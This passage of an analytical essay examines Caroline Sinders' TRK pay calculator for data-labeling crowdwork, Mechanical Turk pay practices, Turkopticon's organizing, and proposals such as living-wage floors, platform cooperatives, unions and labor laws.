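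To set a price, 11 clients multiplied their time estimate by the local minimum wage, often $12 an hour, and two paid slightly more. Another 11 picked a sum that felt right, such as 50 cents, and three divided their budget by the number of tasks. The rest followed a boss's instructions, the platform's suggestion or their own sense of what a type of task was worth.

This largely supports Sinders. The clients who picked a sum ignored time, and those who started from the minimum wage could still end up paying less than that. A client who aims for $12 an hour and guesses that a task takes five minutes will offer $1. If it takes eight, the worker earns $7.50 an hour. But some clients thought about time without a calculator to prompt them, and at least one measured it for a different purpose, to reject submissions that arrived much faster than the team's own trials. The sample was not representative,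 because students found participants partly through their own networks and most participants were researchers rather than companies.

However, well-meaning clients may account for little of the low pay. Hara and colleagues found that the average client paid $11.58 per hour of completed work, far more than the average worker earned, though the median client paid $4.57. Many clients posted only a handful of tasks, while a few posted huge numbers at low prices, and one posted more than 400,000. Sinders told The Nation that the calculator was mainly for small startups, research labs, artists and individuals. If all of them raised their prices, pay would barely change for workers who depend on the high-volume clients.

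Logs don't show a client's intentions, so the large clients may have made honest mistakes too, but a company that buys hundreds of thousands of tasks has good reason to find out how long they take. The Nation attributes low pay to "outright lowballing" as well as bad estimates, and the TRK team says clients misprice tasks "accidentally or on purpose". A calculator can correct only accidental mispricing, and The Nation argues that Amazon could prevent the deliberate kind by setting limits on prices. Amazon did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

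Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021), which promoted a wage pledge for researchers, reported that wages had not meaningfully increased despite growing awareness of low pay. It argued that researchers should pay more rather than leave Mechanical Turk, because leaving would deprive workers of income they relied on.

### Objections to the calculator

Washington State is an odd choice to represent a global workforce. Sinders told Zuckerman that the team looked at the two largest groups of Mechanical Turk workers, in the United States and India, and chose the United States because its cost of living was higher. They picked Washington for its high minimum wage and because Amazon is based there, which Sinders called "pure poetry". Yet Diehm and Sinders write that prices should reflect the living wage where the workers are, and a price based on Seattle could be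 far above a living wage in much of India.

There is still a practical case for a high benchmark. A client who opens a task to everyone does not know who will take it, and a price that covers the cost of living in Seattle will cover it in most other places. Clients who restrict a task to one country could use a local figure, and more than a quarter of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' data had a location requirement. But local prices encourage clients to send work where people earn least.

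Sinders acknowledges that the calculator also leaves out taxes. Employees pay tax on a living wage too, so the calculator would only need to add the extra tax that contractors pay. If that came to 10 percent of their income, for example, the price of a 20-second task would have to rise from 10.9 cents to about 12.2.

A more basic disagreement is whether fair pay should depend on time or results. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two, and note that some people consider a flat rate for each result fair because the result is what matters. Sinders' calculator uses an hourly wage to set a flat rate per task. At 11 cents per image, someone who takes 15 seconds to label each one earns $26.40 per working hour, while someone who takes 30 seconds earns $13.20. A client who believes in paying for results would accept that difference. But if the aim is for everyone who works a full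 day to earn a living, the calculator achieves it only for people who work at least as fast as estimated.

Sinders replies to such objections that the calculator is a provocation. She told Motherboard that it was still an early alpha version and that she hoped it would make researchers and companies rethink what they considered fair. This answers the complaint about Washington well, because a provocation does not have to model the world's labor markets, but it is a weaker defense of the outdated minimum wage. The launch post recommends the calculator to journalists who want to check whether a company pays fairly. A journalist who used the $11 threshold in 2020 could have approved pay of $12 an hour, $1.50 below the legal minimum for employees in Washington.

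### Fair Work and advertised rates

Seven months before Sinders released the calculator, Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019) presented a tool in *Fair Work* that addresses the hardest part of the problem, estimating time. A client adds the Fair Work script to a task with one line of code. The script asks workers how long the task took, combines their answers and automatically pays a bonus if the price falls short of a minimum wage.

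Suppose a client offers 11 cents for a task it estimates will take 20 seconds, but workers report that it takes 40. At Washington's 2020 minimum wage of $13.50 an hour, 40 seconds of work is worth 15 cents, so the script would add 4 cents for each task. Sinders' calculator uses the client's 20-second estimate, so the original price would have passed.

Whiting and colleagues found that workers' reported times were close to the times they observed, which eases the worry that workers will exaggerate. They also found that Fair Work estimated payments more accurately than clients did, which supports Sinders' claim that clients are bad at judging time. Under Fair Work, workers who are slower than the combined estimate still earn less than the target, and asking how long a task took does not capture the time spent finding it. Like the calculator, Fair Work needs a client who is willing to use it.

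Platforms can factor task time into their prices themselves. Appen, which bought CrowdFlower in 2019, told The Nation that it used AI to predict how long tasks should take and tried to comply with local minimum wages in more than 130 countries. However, its code of ethics described pay above the minimum wage as a goal, and workers would be underpaid if the predicted time were too short, just as they are when a client underestimates it. Prolific, where clients recruit people for research and AI tasks, now offers clients a built-in pay calculator and recommended rates. This is close to what Sinders wanted from Mechanical Turk, but clients still set the price.

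Evidence on what labelers earned in 2025 and 2026 is much more limited than Hara and colleagues' logs. Official figures show that the gap between advertised and effective pay persists in other kinds of gig work. The City of Seattle's *App-Based Worker Research* reports that app-based workers, such as delivery drivers, earned an average of $30.12 per hour of active work in 2024 and 2025, but only about $16 after counting all their time online and related expenses. Labelers don't have a driver's mileage costs, so their gap may be smaller, but they also wait and search for tasks without pay.

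Expert labeling is a different market from the one Sinders studied in 2020. AI companies now also hire professionals to write and check training examples, and someone with scarce skills can presumably refuse a low rate more easily than someone who sorts pictures of stop signs. DataAnnotation recruits software engineers for flexible work outside their day jobs. It advertises more than 16,000 coding tasks a week and more than 1,900 active developers, or about eight tasks per developer each week. Without knowing how long the tasks take, nobody can tell whether this is enough work to live on.

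HumanSignal, which runs a similar network, promises to show contributors the hourly or per-task rate before they start. An hourly rate solves the problem of hidden time during a project, but contributors still earn nothing while they wait for one. HumanSignal's sign-up page carried the heading "All projects are currently full".

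## What Sinders proposes for better conditions and transparency

Sinders' proposals range from a content warning on a single task to running a labeling platform out of a public library. The smaller ones are features of TRK, and the larger ones come from the 2020 essay with Diehm. Sinders had Mechanical Turk in mind for nearly all of them, but Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The proposals remain relevant because companies still need labeled data and now buy it elsewhere.

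### What a worker learns before starting

TRK's labeling tool runs in a web browser and handles images and text. Sinders described it on Reimagining the Internet, and the team's entry for Distributed Design adds some details. It works roughly like this:

1. The client uploads a dataset and explains who they are, what the data contain, when they made the dataset and what they want it for.
2. The client adds something like a warning label, so that workers know what they are about to see.
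3. The worker reads a preview that contains only text, then accepts or rejects the task.
4. A worker who accepts can choose to leave some information, such as who they are and where they come from.
5. The tool adds the information from both sides to the dataset as plain text.

The last two steps follow a proposal called "datasheets for datasets", which would give every dataset a standard record of how people made it. Sinders also calls this "data ingredients", like the list on a food package. If a hate speech filter kept missing insults that are common in Kenya, an auditor could check the record to see whether any of the labelers came from there.

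Sinders' descriptions of the record don't mention pay, which is odd for a project about wages. The auditor could learn where the labelers lived but not what they earned. Personal details can also put labelers at risk. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025), a history of a group that organizes Mechanical Turk workers, quotes a worker's account of a client who discovered a colleague's real name and threatened to report her to the authorities over bad reviews. TRK sensibly lets labelers leave these details out, though this leaves gaps in the record.

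The text-only preview is probably the best idea in the tool, because it lets workers learn that an image shows a corpse without having to see it. Diehm and Sinders cite a 2019 report that Rev exposed freelance transcribers to violent recordings, which a line of text beforehand would have let them decline. But clients can only warn about material they have looked at, and someone who has collected 100,000 images from social media may be hiring labelers because nobody has sorted them. Moderators have the same problem with new posts, so the preview suits labeling better than moderation.

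A warning also probably can't protect someone who needs the money. Krystal Kauffman began working on Mechanical Turk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) responds to the suggestion that workers simply chose low pay by writing that she had "no meaningful choice". Workers who would miss the rent if they turned down disturbing images have no meaningful choice either. Kauffman says the marketing for this work targeted single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities. If everyone with other options heeds the warning, the worst images will go to people like them, and an intersectional feminist project should not want that.

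Workers could more easily refuse a task if another were available at the same pay. Brookings recommends that companies let workers switch away from potentially harmful tasks. The former moderator who co-wrote DAIR's proposal imagines software that sorts posts by severity and assigns them based on how long a moderator has been on shift and what they have recently seen. Each desk would have a red button for immediate help. Unlike TRK, which needs only an honest client, such a system needs an employer who will keep paying people while they recover.

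### Paying a local living wage

Diehm and Sinders object that Mechanical Turk's advertised rates were only suggestions. They would tie prices to local living wages instead, even though this rewards clients for sending work to cheaper countries.

If a living wage is $16 an hour in one country and $4 in another, a set of labels that costs the client $1,000 in the first country would cost $250 in the second.

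Outsourcing firms already have an incentive to move the work, though. Pidoux and colleagues note that these firms often choose locations for their labor costs and old colonial ties, and give France and Madagascar as an example. Without a wage floor, firms can pay as little as the most desperate worker will accept, so a floor in both countries could narrow the gap. In their questionnaire, which mostly reached people in Kenya, 47 of the 58 workers who reported their salary earned $500 a month or less. (The paper gives the total as 42, apparently because it leaves out the five who earned less than $100.) Kenya's average was $590. An average is not a living wage, but these figures suggest that a local standard could raise pay for some of these workers.

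A pay floor that applies in only one country could drive work to another, and Meta has already shown that it can easily move moderation from Kenya to Ghana. Local floors also can't deliver equal pay for equal work, because they are based on the local cost of living. People who think a labeler in Nairobi should earn the same per image as one in Seattle will reject the proposal even if it works as intended.

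It is also unclear who should set the rate. Irani recalls well-meaning clients who wanted a quick answer about a good minimum wage. No answer had broad support among workers, and raising the question carelessly could start what they called "mega-drama". American workers also can't safely agree on a rate among themselves, because US antitrust law treats contractors as separate companies and a shared price can look like price fixing. A minimum rate would therefore have to come from clients, platforms or a change in the law.

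### Letting workers rate clients

Diehm and Sinders' main example of accountability is Turkopticon, which Irani and Six Silberman created in about 2009. It was a browser extension and website where Mechanical Turk workers reviewed clients, so others could check a client's record before accepting a task. This avoids a weakness of TRK, where workers have to trust what clients say about themselves. According to Irani, 20,000 workers a month wrote reviews on Turkopticon at its peak. Diehm and Sinders wanted to combine worker-moderated tools like this with a simpler, open-source labeling platform.

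In Irani's gloomier assessment, Amazon had done nothing after ten years of reviews to fix the causes of the problems workers reported, and the volunteers who maintained the site were burning out. She felt that Amazon was exploiting their unpaid work to keep a harmful system going. From 2019, she helped turn Turkopticon into an organization run by workers, and only they could vote on key decisions.

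Their biggest campaign was against mass rejections. A client on Mechanical Turk could reject finished work, keep it and pay nothing. Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which is the share of their submitted tasks that clients had accepted. A low rate shut workers out of better jobs. Sherry Stanley, who became Turkopticon's lead organizer, once did about 80 simple tasks for a client, who rejected all of them.

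Eighty rejections would lower the approval rate to 99.9 percent for a worker with 100,000 approved tasks and no earlier rejections, but to 92.6 percent for one with 1,000. The organizers asked Amazon to count no more than ten rejections a day when a client rejected everything, which would have left the second worker at 99 percent. They did not ask for payment for the rejected work, because they accepted that some workers did a bad job.

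Amazon met them several times over three years but did not agree even to this. In 2022 a client called AI Insights rejected 70,000 one-cent tasks, worth $700 in total. Six months later, Amazon admitted the rejections were a mistake but refused to compensate anyone.

Organizing did achieve some smaller things. Turkopticon set up a way to get mistakenly suspended accounts reinstated and sent Amazon a weekly report on bad clients. 404 Media reported that the group also raised money for workers who suddenly lost access to their accounts. But workers had no say in whether the platform would close. Kauffman writes that Amazon showed its closure notice to only a fraction of workers and clients, and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. Workers had about a month to find other income.

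### Who should own the platform

The most ambitious proposal is to change who owns the platform. Diehm and Sinders suggest a platform cooperative that its workers or users would own and govern. Participants in Sinders' 2019 workshops suggested making the platform part of local government or a public library, or setting it up as a large nonprofit.

The workshops were part of Feminist Data Set and drew people from more than ten countries, including India, Turkey, Brazil and South Korea. Participants had trouble improving Mechanical Turk while it remained a for-profit business. Diehm and Sinders conclude that for-profit structures greatly worsen the imbalances workers face, and that such platforms therefore "cannot be intersectionally feminist".

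The workshops can't support a claim that strong. The essay doesn't say how many people took part, whether any of them had done crowdwork, or which improvements they considered and why those failed. People who attend a workshop on feminist AI may well already distrust Amazon, and their failure to think of a solution doesn't prove that none exists. Sinders told Waag that the project's workshops are for gathering feedback and people's thoughts and desires about technology. They are a good way to collect ideas, such as the public library, but they can't test whether a library would treat workers better than Amazon did.

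Sinders' own objection to Wikimedia's volunteer labor implies that being a nonprofit doesn't guarantee good working conditions. A profit motive doesn't rule out good pay either, since more than half of the moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues studied near Seattle earned at least $90,000 a year. Showing that a company with shareholders will always cut labor costs when it can would require evidence about companies, which the workshops don't provide.

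Irani also held workshops, where forty Mechanical Turk workers discussed Turkopticon's future. The group that formed there aimed to make Mechanical Turk "a good job". These workers depended on the platform and wanted to fix it, even though Amazon owned it. They later failed to win a cap on rejections, which supports Diehm and Sinders' pessimism better than anything in the essay does, although it concerns only one company.

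A cooperative's members could have voted for the cap, but they would still need clients. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Amazon offered workers in 190 countries, around the clock, with no minimum project size. A new cooperative could not match that, and if its members paid themselves a living wage, competitors could undercut them. Diehm and Sinders name no cooperative that has won a large labeling contract. Their example of an alternative is LibreTaxi, which their footnote describes as a free and open-source alternative to Uber, but an open-source license doesn't show who owns the business.

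Good intentions haven't been enough elsewhere. Sama calls itself an "ethical AI company", yet Pidoux and colleagues cite a Time investigation that found its Kenyan employees earning less than $2 an hour for work on ChatGPT. They also cite research suggesting that conditions at outsourcing firms can improve when clients demand it. A cooperative would probably do best with clients who already care about conditions, such as universities and public bodies. It might also do well in expert labeling, where clients pay for skill rather than volume. A public library seems unlikely to label data for Meta, but it could start with its own archives, which need describing anyway.

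### Who keeps a free tool running

Sinders told Zuckerman that TRK can only go so far as an art project before it would have to become a startup. It has an interface for labeling, but Sinders doesn't describe any system for paying workers, settling disputes or bringing in enough clients to provide steady work, all of which a replacement for Mechanical Turk would need.

It is unclear whether TRK's site still works or whether anyone maintains it. The team put the code on GitHub under the MIT license, which allows anyone to copy and improve it but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In the launch post, Sinders wrote that open source "isn't a panacea" and that publishing code was not enough. For that reason, TRK has an interface that people without technical training can use, though the interface also needs maintenance.

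Turkopticon shows how difficult this can be, even for a tool with thousands of users. Irani first tried teaching two workers to code, but the system depended on many layers of software that take years to learn. Irani then hired two undergraduates to look for an off-the-shelf replacement, but the only one flexible enough, Airtable, was too expensive. Volunteer engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition eventually took over maintenance under the workers' direction, while the organizers asked supporters for regular donations. TRK would need a similar group, but it never had as many users to recruit from.

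### Unions, lawsuits and laws

Workers have also pursued changes of their own, which grew out of disputes with employers rather than Sinders' proposals. Brookings lists the African Content Moderators Union, a global alliance of moderators' unions and Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Organizing is risky. Moderators in Turkey allege that a TikTok contractor fired them for trying to unionize, and the African union's leaders, who co-wrote the study with Pidoux and colleagues, say they lost their jobs in retaliation for their advocacy. In that study, 14 of the 15 people with contracts of less than three months had worked for Sama. An employer using contracts that short can let an organizer's contract expire instead of firing them.

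A recent court ruling in Kenya may help. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it gives outsourced workers in general the right to join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. Moderators at outsourcing firms could gain a great deal if courts apply the ruling to them.

Lawsuits have been slower to produce results. Brookings reports that a Kenyan court allowed a case over the mass layoff of moderators to proceed, but this only gives the moderators a chance to argue it. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators in another case are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings from Meta and Samasource Kenya, an average of 120 million each. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that accountability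 for the moderators' mental health was still in dispute in November 2026. Brookings compares suing one company at a time to whack-a-mole, since a win in one country does little for workers in another.

Legislation could reach more people. The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives member states until December 2026 to introduce rules on employment status and the software that manages workers. The Next Web says crowdwork platforms fall within its scope. If European labelers become employees, they could gain the minimum wage and sick pay that contractors lack. Chile has also passed a law on the status of platform workers.

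These laws would do little for moderators in Nairobi, because they usually already have an employer. These moderators would benefit more from a supply-chain law that made Meta responsible for conditions at its subcontractors. Brookings wants international bodies to clarify who is responsible in such arrangements, following the UN's principles on business and human rights. Kauffman writes that the United States, where Amazon and Meta are based, still has no comprehensive federal framework to protect data workers.
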